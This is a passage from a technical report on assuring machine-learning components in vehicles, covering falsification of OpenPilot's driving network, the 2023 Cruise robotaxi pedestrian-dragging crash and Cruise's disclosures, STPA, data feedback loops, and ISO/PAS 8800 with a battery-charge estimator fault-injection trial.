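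| Property | Runs that found a counterexample | Images with a counterexample | Average restarts | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-line confidence | 17% | 4 of 10 | 88.2 | 223 s |
| Lane-line location | 47% | 6 of 10 | 60.3 | 124 s |
| Confidence in cars ahead | 58% | 6 of 10 | 46.5 | 197 s |

Nine of the ten images had a counterexample for at least one property. In one case, a slightly grainy version of a photograph moved the end of the right-hand lane line by 1.118 metres, so the road appeared to curve gently to the right. A person could still make out everything in the picture.

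The study also tested whether falsifiers work on a network that people use. Von Stein and Elbaum started from the DNNF framework, whose developers had tried it on 52 networks, including some for ACAS Xu. Each of the 52 had one input and at most ten output values. Supercombo has four inputs and 6,472 output values, and it uses an operation that DNNF had not handled before. Adapting DNNF took about 80 hours and 300 lines of code, most of them tests. That is little work for a carmaker, but the resulting tool handled only three properties on a few images.

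Von Stein and Elbaum conclude that preparing the network and the property takes far longer than the search. Their timings support this for two of the properties, but for lane-line confidence the search took 143 of the 223 seconds.

It is harder to judge how much the counterexamples matter for safety. Supercombo takes its own earlier state as an input, and the researchers kept that state constant. On the road, the effect of a disturbed image could fade or build up over the next few images. The study included no simulated or real driving, so it does not show whether a one-metre shift in a lane line in one prediction would make the car leave its lane.

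The distance of 10 came from examples supplied with the framework, not from measurements of a camera or of what people tolerate. Random noise of the same size hardly changed supercombo's output on the ten images where the researchers tried it. The counterexamples are therefore most worrying if an attacker can alter the image. They are weaker evidence about ordinary camera noise, which isn't chosen to cause errors.

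In Assurance 2.0 terms, each counterexample is a rebutting defeater for the claim that supercombo is robust within this distance. It does not by itself rebut the claim that OpenPilot is safe enough, because that also depends on the driver, the rest of the software and how often such images occur.

### Counting counterexamples

A yes-or-no verifier treats a network with one counterexample near an image the same as a network with a million. Downing (2023), in *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposes measuring the share instead:

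(misclassified inputs in the neighbourhood) / (all inputs in the neighbourhood)

In the two-unit network, the claim that y stays below 0.5 for all x from 0 to 1 is false. A quantitative analysis would also measure the share of that range where y is 0.5 or more, which is half.

Counting the inputs that make a neural network behave in a given way is harder than finding one such input. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) shows that this counting problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Its method translates a network into such a formula and provides guarantees about the count, but the researchers applied it only to binarized networks, whose weights and activations take just two values. The paper also suggests counting how many inputs with a hidden trigger produce the answer an attacker wants,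 or how often a prediction changes with a person's recorded gender.

In their workshop paper *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, Downing and Bultan (2023) call for research on methods that are both scalable and sound, meaning that their guarantees are certain to be correct. According to the paper, symbolic methods reason about the whole neighbourhood at once but do not scale to networks of realistic size, while sampling works on large networks but cannot give a sound guarantee.

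Random sampling can leave many counterexamples undetected. If a tester tries 10,000 random noisy copies of an image and the network gets them all right, the share of copies it gets wrong is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. But even if noise could only make each pixel one step brighter or darker, an image of 256 by 512 pixels would have 2^131,072 noisy copies. A share of 0.03% would be about 10^39,453 counterexamples, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

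When the noise is random, the share is more useful than a single counterexample because it estimates how often the network will fail. But with a camera that takes 20 images a second, a limit of 0.03% would still allow a failure about every three minutes. The share also gives every altered image equal weight, although frost, glare and dirt make some alterations more likely than others. Engineers would have to weight the images by how often they occur on the road before using the share in a safety case.

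### How far the programme matched the aim

None of the ten talk titles mentions a safety case or a safety standard. Titles are weak evidence, since a short paper on a testing method can discuss ISO 26262 without naming it in the title, and the group sessions could have covered either subject. But the full text of the OpenPilot study doesn't mention safety cases or safety standards either. Cheng's abstract defines "assurance" as the reliability, interpretability and robustness of learned models, which is narrower than what an assurance case covers.

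Part of the gap comes from vocabulary. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) treats safety as a property of a whole system and dependability as a property of one unit, and notes that machine-learning papers often use "safety" loosely to mean dependability. By these definitions, most of the talks were about dependability, which is the first word in the workshop's name. The talk on feedback loops was an exception because it covered how a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

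This emphasis also appeared outside the workshop. At a 2022 meeting on dependable computing, the software testing researcher Lionel Briand argued that engineers should test the whole system as well as its neural network. According to a summary by Ceccarelli, he said that most research tested only the network.

Software engineers were already working on safety cases before the workshop, though. The SMIRK team presented theirs at a requirements engineering conference in September 2023, three months earlier. The workshop's programme is therefore better evidence of what its speakers were working on than of the field as a whole.

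### Where the different communities meet

Askarpour and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, surveyed research on machine learning in safety-critical systems by sorting the venues into safety, software and machine learning. A similar division helps to explain why researchers offer such different evidence for the same kind of component. The boundaries in this table are approximate:

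| Community | Groups | Meetings | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | York, Fraunhofer | SAFECOMP and its workshop WAISE | Hazard analyses, safety cases, estimates of risk |
| Software engineering | Toronto, Waterloo, Virginia | ICSE, FSE, DeepTest | Checkable requirements, tests, analyses of standards |
| Formal verification | Stanford | ICML's verification workshop, VNN-COMP | Proofs and counterexamples |
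| Dependable computing | Several | DSML | Behaviour under faults and attacks |

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, is much older than SE4SafeML and held its 43rd edition in 2024. That year's workshops accepted 36 of 64 submissions, according to Schweitzer Online's *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops*. WAISE, one of SAFECOMP's regular workshops, is about safety engineering for AI. The position papers at SAFECOMP in 2023 included one by Burton and Herd on complexity, uncertainty and the safety of machine learning.

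Fraunhofer, a German organisation for applied research, has two institutes in this field. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) attributes uncertainty to unpredictable surroundings and noisy sensors as well as to the learned model. Schneider (2022), in *Safety-critical systems with Machine Learning component*, lists hazard analyses, safety concepts and safety cases among the work of Fraunhofer IESE. An engineer trained in these methods would first identify what could hurt someone and ask for test results later, whereas von Stein and Elbaum started with a network and looked for what could make it fail.

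Several other workshops in 2023 covered some of the same topics. DeepTest, in its fourth year at ICSE, listed the safety and security of systems based on deep learning among its topics. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* had eight invited speakers on proofs alone. The topics in SafeAI's call for papers on EasyChair included safety standards and certification, reward hacking, and artificial general intelligence. One question at DSML (2023) was whether systems with complex models can comply with the requirements for safety-critical systems, which is close to the central question about safety standards.

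Software engineering researchers were therefore studying the subject before SE4SafeML. The workshop's most distinctive aim was to decide which problems software engineers should be responsible for. The research groups were already connected in other ways. Rick Salay, for example, led the 2017 analysis of ISO 26262 at Waterloo and later wrote the human-performance requirements with Hu and Chechik.

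### After December 2023

No second edition of the workshop is on record. In September 2026, its website still showed only the 2023 meeting, and SE4SafeML's *All Editions* lists one edition. The proceedings contain no research agenda or account of the group sessions, so if participants agreed on which problems software engineers should be responsible for, they did not publish that agreement there.

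Despite its similar name, the SAFE-ML workshop is about secure, accountable and verifiable machine learning, with an emphasis on privacy, vulnerabilities and bias. Its organisers counted its April 2025 meeting in Naples as the first and have since announced a second. RAIE's *3rd International Workshop on Responsible AI Engineering*, also in 2025, invited work on requirements for AI safety. In December 2025, QuEMaLeS's *Quality Evaluation of ML-based Software Systems 2025* included a survey of existing AI standards and an analysis of the machine-learning part of ASPICE, a model that carmakers use to assess their suppliers' development processes.

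Larger bodies later published the kind of document that SE4SafeML's organisers had hoped to begin. In April 2024, Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, held a week-long seminar on the assurance of autonomous systems and published a report on its technical, organisational, ethical and legal discussions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has a chapter on a research agenda to bridge machine learning and safety engineering.

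The US National Science Foundation, which helped to fund the OpenPilot study, also held a workshop on the science of safe AI. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants discussed which safety properties can be stated rigorously and whether everyday uses and critical decisions need different assurance. The question of what to specify was thus still open 13 years after Spanfelner and colleagues raised it for cars.

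Some of the speakers' research has moved closer to safety cases. One example is AMLAS-r, a 2025 extension of York's method by Hu, Marsso and colleagues. It shows that software engineering and safety engineering can be combined, but it is not evidence that the San Francisco workshop caused the shift, because their work on vision began well before the event.

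## The Cruise robotaxi crash and the people around a learned component

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The car was empty and belonged to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran a robotaxi service in the city. The SE4SafeML workshop took place in San Francisco two months later.

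Most of the public evidence is in a filing that Cruise (2024) made to California's utilities regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise told the authorities, and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and neither evaluates the company's safety processes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline and drew the safety lessons they leave out. He recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith (2024) points out that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel and the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

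### The crash, second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her:

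| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
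| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police considered that driver most at fault, and nobody disputes that the Nissan started the accident.

### What the robotaxi perceived

The robotaxi's perception worked well for most of this time. It had tracked the woman for over 30 seconds and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. A learned model also correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane in time. The car more than doubled its speed while she was still in front of it, which Koopman notes may have broken a California rule on approaching people in crossings.

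At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan in the next lane were already consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own, and did not check whether the two might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the car classified her only intermittently, and it finally braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

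Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. It requested braking half a second later than that. Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the robotaxi needed to request braking. A human driver would have had less chance of avoiding her. Exponent allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over 1 second to brake, and only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. Koopman replies that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions, so it can't excuse a slow car by comparing it with a human driver.

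A safety case for the learned components would have covered some of this, including a requirement to detect pedestrians, which the car met until the Nissan hit her. Whether that requirement would have covered a person tumbling off a car roof depends on how the engineers wrote it. SMIRK's requirements leave out people lying on the road, and one of its programmed rules rejects any pedestrian in mid-air. The failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision is harder to cover because the gap was in how the planner used the predictions, which may have been good.

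### Why it moved again

How a Cruise car responded to a collision depended partly on what it had hit and where on the car the impact was. For a frontal collision with a person, the right response was an emergency stop. After a less severe collision, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. The industry calls the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, although the term means only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

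Exponent's account of the robotaxi's choice has four steps:

1. The woman was so close to the car that its body hid her from the lidars (laser sensors) that it used to locate objects. They could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
2. From this poor position estimate, the software classified the impact as a side collision and selected the pull-over.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But someone had mislabelled the edge of that lane in its map, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
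4. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A monitor that compares the rotation of the car's wheels eventually stopped the car, after her body had made one of them slip. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

A better pedestrian classifier would probably not have prevented the dragging. According to Exponent, the intermittent classification did not affect the response, because after a collision the software treats anything that isn't a vehicle as a person. The important error was in the software's estimate of her position. Exponent also found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so most of this hazard falls under SOTIF, although the mislabelled map is an ordinary data error.

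A safety case for the learned component alone would therefore have missed the main problem. AMLAS, the method used for SMIRK, takes the system's safety requirements as given, so a team using it would have no reason to notice that a requirement such as "after hitting a person, do not move until you know where they are" was missing.

### The remote staff

Cruise had contractors in Arizona who could see and hear through the car's cameras and microphones. They connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over, because Cruise had designed it to act without them. According to an interviewer's notes, one contractor saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and said "you could see and hear the bumps". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

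The remote operators' knowledge of the crash was also slow to reach the rest of the company. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did. Cruise first recorded the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to upgrade it. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood two to three car lengths long, but the pictures didn't reach the company's database until 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told his colleagues. Nobody is known to have interviewed the remote operators until more than a week later.

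A safety case for a detector would include none of this. A case for the whole service would need a claim about the remote staff, such as "an operator will prevent unsafe movement after a collision". A reviewer could have rebutted that claim by pointing out that the car waited 0.05 seconds, while an operator needs a few seconds to connect.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver would very likely have noticed that the car had just run someone over, even if they had stopped paying close attention beforehand, as people who supervise automation often do.

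### What Cruise told the authorities

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA), and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed its driverless cars. In each meeting an engineer tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but the internet connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. In notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue".

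NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the DMV didn't receive it until ten days later. City officials, who saw the video without interruptions, immediately asked about the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, which a paralegal prepared with little oversight, omitted the dragging, even though the agency requires a description of events after the crash. Hours after its communications staff knew it was false, Cruise was still telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

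The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its staff.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone intended to mislead them. Its strongest evidence is that Cruise sent the full video to one agency on the same day it supposedly hid it from another. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and it reports that employees recalled a colleague feeling lucky that the DMV had not noticed. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, and that Cruise had offered California $75,000 to settle allegations that could bring a fine of $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence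 an investigation, which makes the law firm's conclusion seem lenient. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

On 3 October, engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they could improve its ability to detect people underneath a car or outside the area right next to it. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the fleet's overall record, and the chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case". The crash was the fleet's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but those miles were the wrong evidence for this decision. What had failed was the car's response after hitting a person, and driving tests that response only when a car hits someone, which had happened once.

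No safety case for a learned component covers such a decision. Once the car is in service, though, even the component's safety case depends on the organisation, because someone has to report each failure and reopen the claims it contradicts. Cruise's remote operators, like the Nimrod's mechanics, were cut off from the people who needed to know what they had seen.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

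Nancy Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases appeared earlier, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems in advance. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an agency, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, which is its current set of assumptions about the process. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part works as built.

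An analyst works in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, command and feedback channel.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each answer is an unsafe control action.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and write constraints to prevent it.

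In the Cruise crash, the loss is an injury and the hazard is a car that moves while a person is under or right beside it. The controller is the driving software, and the command is "pull over after a collision". Feedback comes from the lidars, cameras, wheel sensors and map, and the remote operator can provide more.

| Question | Unsafe control action | In the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted? | The car stays in a live lane and another vehicle hits it | No |
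| Given? | The car pulls over with a person underneath | Yes |
| Too early? | The car pulls over before an operator has looked | Yes |
| Continued too long? | The car keeps moving after a wheel starts to slip | Yes, for about 5 seconds |

In step 4, the analyst works out what the software's process model would have to contain for the software to give the command with a person underneath the car. It would have to contain two false assumptions, "the impact was on the side" and "this is not yet the outermost lane". The analyst then looks for feedback that could have corrected them and finds a camera with her legs in view and a wheel sensor whose signal the software treated as degraded driving ability. A reasonable constraint is that after contact with anything that might be a person, the car must stay still until it has located that person or an operator has confirmed that the way is clear.

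The first row of the table shows the drawback of this constraint. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had heavily criticised them for blocking traffic. An STPA diagram would show that pressure as another influence on the design, and the analyst could ask whether anyone had checked its effect on safety.

The same questions apply one level up, to the DMV, which controls Cruise through its permits and whose feedback includes what Cruise tells it about crashes. According to the suspension order, the DMV's process model after the meeting on 3 October did not include the dragging, which the DMV learned of from another agency. The unsafe control action is a suspension that comes too late. A possible constraint is that the regulator must receive the complete recording directly, rather than rely on a company's video call.

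### Objections to STPA

The method takes a lot of work. A system with 50 commands yields 200 questions before the analyst considers any circumstances. If five circumstances matter, each with three possible values, every question has 243 versions, for a total of 48,600. Users of STPA reply that they start with a coarse diagram and add detail only where a hazard depends on it. This helps, but someone must still decide where to stop, as with the search for defeaters.

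That decision makes the result depend on the analyst. The example above is also easier than a real analysis, because its outcome is known. The analyst doesn't need to imagine the Nissan, though, which helps because Cruise's staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical" and an analyst who agreed might have left it out. Asking when it would be hazardous to pull over after a collision leads to the case of a person under the car, however they got there. STPA is most convincing here, because the analyst examines the car's own commands, which are far fewer than the ways to have an accident. The choice of which controllers to draw is harder to defend, because an analyst employed by the company may not think to include its lawyers.

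STPA also gives no probabilities, and engineers sometimes need them. Let p be the chance that a person is under the car after a suspected contact, and q the chance that waiting in the lane leads to another crash. If the two harms are h_p and h_q, waiting is better when

p · h_p > q · h_q

With invented values of 1 in 20 for p and 1 in 1,000 for q, waiting is better unless the second crash would be more than 50 times as harmful. STPA identifies both sides of this comparison but cannot supply the numbers. Leveson replies that nobody can credibly estimate the probability of a design error or a management decision, so a calculation that includes such an estimate is misleading. Her argument is persuasive for the lawyers' silence, but less so for p and q, which a company could estimate from collision records. STPA is therefore best used to find claims for a safety case, which still needs other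 evidence about how often things go wrong.

### When a model's outputs change its data

People also affect a learned component through its data, and the component can in turn affect them. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five kinds of loop by what a decision changes:

- Sampling: who uses the system. People with foreign accents may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so it receives even less of their speech.
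- Individual: the person. News recommendations can shift a reader's opinions.
- Feature: what the system can observe about the person. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score.
- Model: the training data. A lender learns who repays only from those to whom it lends.
- Outcome: the result being predicted. A lender who expects a default charges more interest, which makes a default more likely.

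The model loop could affect the invented pedestrian detector from the start of the report. It missed 12 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 10 of the misses were among 40 wheelchair users. Suppose the company retrains it every year on new road images, but keeps only the pedestrians that the current detector found, because these come with boxes already drawn. The first new training set then contains 30 wheelchair users instead of 40. Suppose also that the miss rate for wheelchair users rises in inverse proportion to their share of the training data:

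| Retrainings | Wheelchair users missed | All pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.18% |
| 4 | 42% | 0.19% |

With these assumptions, the miss rate for wheelchair users approaches 50%. The overall rate approaches 0.22%, so the detector would still satisfy the safety case's subclaim of fewer than 1 miss in 400. The company might not notice the increase, because a test set built the same way would leave out everyone the detector had missed. The company could break the loop by having people label a random sample of images without seeing the detector's output.

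Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe such loops in general. If f_t is the distribution of the data at step t, and D_t stands for everything the system does in that step, including training and giving out predictions, then

f_(t+1) = D_t(f_t)

Ordinary testing assumes that the data do not depend on the model. Veprikov and colleagues prove that the model's errors shrink towards zero under some conditions and grow without limit under others. Errors can shrink because people follow the predictions so closely that the data come to match them. A model of house prices, for example, will look accurate if buyers pay what it predicts. A falling error rate on fresh data is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless a team can show that the data are independent of the model. The experiments used only two synthetic data sets,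 so they don't show how common the effect is in practice.

In the SE4SafeML position paper *Towards Safe ML-based Systems in the Presence of Feedback Loops*, Sumon Biswas, Yining She and Eunsuk Kang argue that these loops are hard to detect with existing software engineering techniques because the harm builds up gradually. They call for new ways to model, test and monitor the loops. In the example above, a tester who examined any single version of the detector would see a small change from the year before. Later work in this area includes *FairSense* (2025), which analyses the long-term fairness of systems with learned components.

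Nothing in the public record suggests that a data loop contributed to the Cruise crash. STPA can still help find such a loop, because the company's retraining process is also a controller, and the analyst can ask where that process gets its feedback.

### Robotaxi recalls and rules since the crash

In December 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could cause them to drive past a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, had continued to record violations after Waymo updated the software, and had asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Like Cruise's managers, Waymo's therefore had to decide whether to keep cars with a known problem on the road. Outsiders could detect this failure more easily than the dragging because the buses had their own cameras, so the evidence did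 not have to come from Waymo.

Some rules now cover the company as well as the car. A 2022 European Union regulation on automated vehicles requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to monitor their vehicles in service. A draft United Nations regulation that a working party approved in January 2026 requires a safety management system and a safety case. In the United States, the voluntary standard UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, specifies a safety case that includes operations, maintenance and safety culture. At the end of 2025, federal rules did not require a safety case for robotaxis, although California's DMV had proposed requiring one with permit applications.

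## ISO/PAS 8800 and its trial on a battery-charge estimator

In December 2024 ISO published a separate document for learned components in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO can issue before it has agreed on a full standard. This one applies to safety-related electronics that use AI in any series-production vehicle except mopeds. According to its introduction, ISO could not write detailed requirements because uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. The document instead gives principles that each developer uses to build an assurance argument for its own project.

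### Where each standard applies

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI and extends ISO 21448 to AI that works as built but is not good enough. Some functions fall under only one of the older standards. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, but ISO 21448 does not, because the controller does not have to perceive its surroundings.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places AI models and the AI system as a whole under ISO/PAS 8800. An AI model is a trained network with its weights, and an AI system contains one or more models along with the steps that prepare their inputs and process their outputs. The programmed steps stay under ISO 26262, as does the complete vehicle function. In SMIRK, the pedestrian detector and the autoencoder would come under ISO/PAS 8800, while the radar program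 and the rule that rejects pedestrians detected in mid-air would come under ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. A team that uses it therefore starts with safety requirements that others have already assigned to the AI system.

### The AI safety lifecycle

Chen and colleagues describe the lifecycle as an extension of the V model. In outline, it runs as follows:

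1. The team starts the assurance argument and takes over the safety requirements allocated to the AI system.
2. It refines them into AI safety requirements that a model can meet and a tester can measure.
3. It chooses the type of model and the architecture around it, specifies and collects the data, and trains the model.
4. It tests the model and the AI system against the AI safety requirements, then checks in the vehicle that these achieve what the vehicle needs.
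5. It analyses the errors it finds, looks for their causes, and changes the data, the model or the requirements.
6. It monitors the system in service and keeps re-evaluating the argument.

The argument is thus meant to develop with the system, a point that *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) also draws from the document. The main addition to the V model is the return path from step 5. If suitable data are hard to find or the model generalises badly, the team can revisit the requirements, narrow the operating conditions or add a second kind of sensor. This suits learned components, because nobody can predict their performance before training. It also lets a team relax a requirement because the model failed it, so the argument has to record why each requirement changed.

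### Deriving requirements for a motorway check

Four engineers at the chip company Qualcomm worked through step 2 for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). They consider a learned component that checks whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the system may offer hands-off driving where it cannot steer safely.

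Under ISO 26262, the hazard rates 2 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability. This combination is too low for any ASIL, so ordinary quality management is enough. ISO 21448 uses a different test, under which any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero needs a closer look at the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk turns out to be too high. They then require the car to use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is inside its ODD, and derive more specific requirements from that one:

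| Starting point | Derived requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of up to 5 m, camera noise, and light or moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads |
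| Safety analysis | The component computes its confidence at least 5 times a second, and the car asks the driver to take over within 100 ms if it drops below 0.80 |
| Known weaknesses | If the position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds, the car alerts the driver and slows to 10 km/h or less |
| Measures outside the car | The car updates its map at least every 24 hours |

The example makes the process easy to follow, but the numbers need more work. At 5 classifications a second, a car makes 180,000 in ten hours. The 99% limit allows 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other limit allows only one. If "one false classification" instead means a single uninterrupted episode, that episode could last six minutes. Slowing to 10 km/h on a motorway is also a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept and report no tests of a component against it.

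### Data, analysis, testing and operation

In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in dealing with data and with the whole life of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 came out a month later and covers both. It gives a dataset its own lifecycle, from requirements and design to maintenance. Teams must analyse how gaps or errors in the data could lead to harm, and trace the links between AI safety requirements and the data requirements that support them in both directions. The SMIRK team had drawn up a table of such links, but a link shows only that someone has thought about the data. SMIRK's requirement for pedestrians of any appearance had supporting data, yet the system still rejected many images of the construction worker.

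For analysis, the document includes a model of how a root cause leads to an error, which in turn leads to a hazardous output. Teams can use established techniques such as fault trees, and one annex has an example of STPA.

Testing covers the model alone, the AI system, and the AI system inside the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues list suitable methods, including statistical tests with confidence intervals, gradient-based searches for failures, and tests with disturbed inputs. Simulation can supply cases that are hard to stage on a road, but the team must then show that simulated and real results agree.

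Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must collect field data, evaluate new risks and respond to any that are unacceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues add that a modified AI system needs fresh approval before it returns to service. That requirement directly addresses retraining, but monitoring still depends on people reporting what they see, which Cruise's remote operators had no effective way to do.

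### Estimating how full a battery is

Skoglund and colleagues work at RISE, which also maintains SMIRK. To find out how an independent assessor could use ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together, they chose a component much simpler than a pedestrian detector.

A battery's state of charge is the charge it still holds, as a percentage of its capacity. No sensor measures this directly. Conventional estimators count the charge that flows in and out, compare the battery's resting voltage with known values, and use models of its chemistry. The learned estimator predicts the state of charge from voltage, current and temperature.

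The worst hazard comes from an estimate that is too low. Suppose the estimator reports 80% when the battery is at 95%. A charger that relied on it alone would add another 20% and overcharge the battery. Overcharging can heat a battery and break down its electrolyte. In extreme cases it causes thermal runaway, in which the heating generates more heat. Skoglund and colleagues name gas escaping into the passenger compartment as the most severe outcome.

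The design puts a programmed monitor beside the learned estimator. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate if using it might lead to thermal runaway. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned estimator and its data, and ISO 26262 covers the monitor. ISO 21448 is unnecessary because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras.

This arrangement lets engineers assign the strictest requirements to the simpler part, which they know how to develop to a high integrity level. It works fully only if the monitor can handle every way the estimator might fail. This monitor handles only some of them, so the estimator keeps some safety requirements of its own.

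To find these, the researchers treated the estimator as a sensor, since the rest of the car uses its output like a sensor reading. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures: a signal can leave its valid range, be off by a constant amount, oscillate, or stick at one value within the range. The researchers assigned each of the standard's safety measures for sensors to the monitor or to the estimator. Three concerns fell to the estimator:

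- During operation, the system must notice when the estimate sticks or oscillates.
- Tests with known patterns must show whether the estimate sticks or is off by a constant amount.
- The system must detect input values outside the valid range and respond to them.

The assessor must also ask whether the training data were good enough and whether they remain valid as conditions change. The second question matters for batteries because their behaviour changes with age.

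None of these concerns includes a number. The study doesn't set a limit on how far an estimate may fall below the true charge or assign the hazard an ASIL, so an assessor would know what to examine but not what result to accept.

### Fixing one bit at a time

The experiment addressed the second concern. Skoglund and colleagues used an existing recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. It had been trained on data from six discharges of a small lithium-ion cell, and it makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of the three inputs. Each input value is scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64 bits.

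In each run, the researchers fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge. They did this for bits 3 to 64, which makes 372 combinations of bit, value and input. They left out the first two bits because changing them could crash the program. They then compared the estimates ŝ from the altered inputs with the estimates s from the original ones:

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²)

Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The position of the bit mattered a great deal. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and the bits after them hold its digits, which matter less and less towards the end. Fixing any of bits 3 to 10 at 1 changed nothing, because they were already 1. For the other exponent bits, the largest effects appeared in different parts of the discharge:

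| Input | Bit fixed at 1 | Charge at which the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% |
| Current | 12 | Above about 73% |
| Temperature | 12 | Below about 33% |

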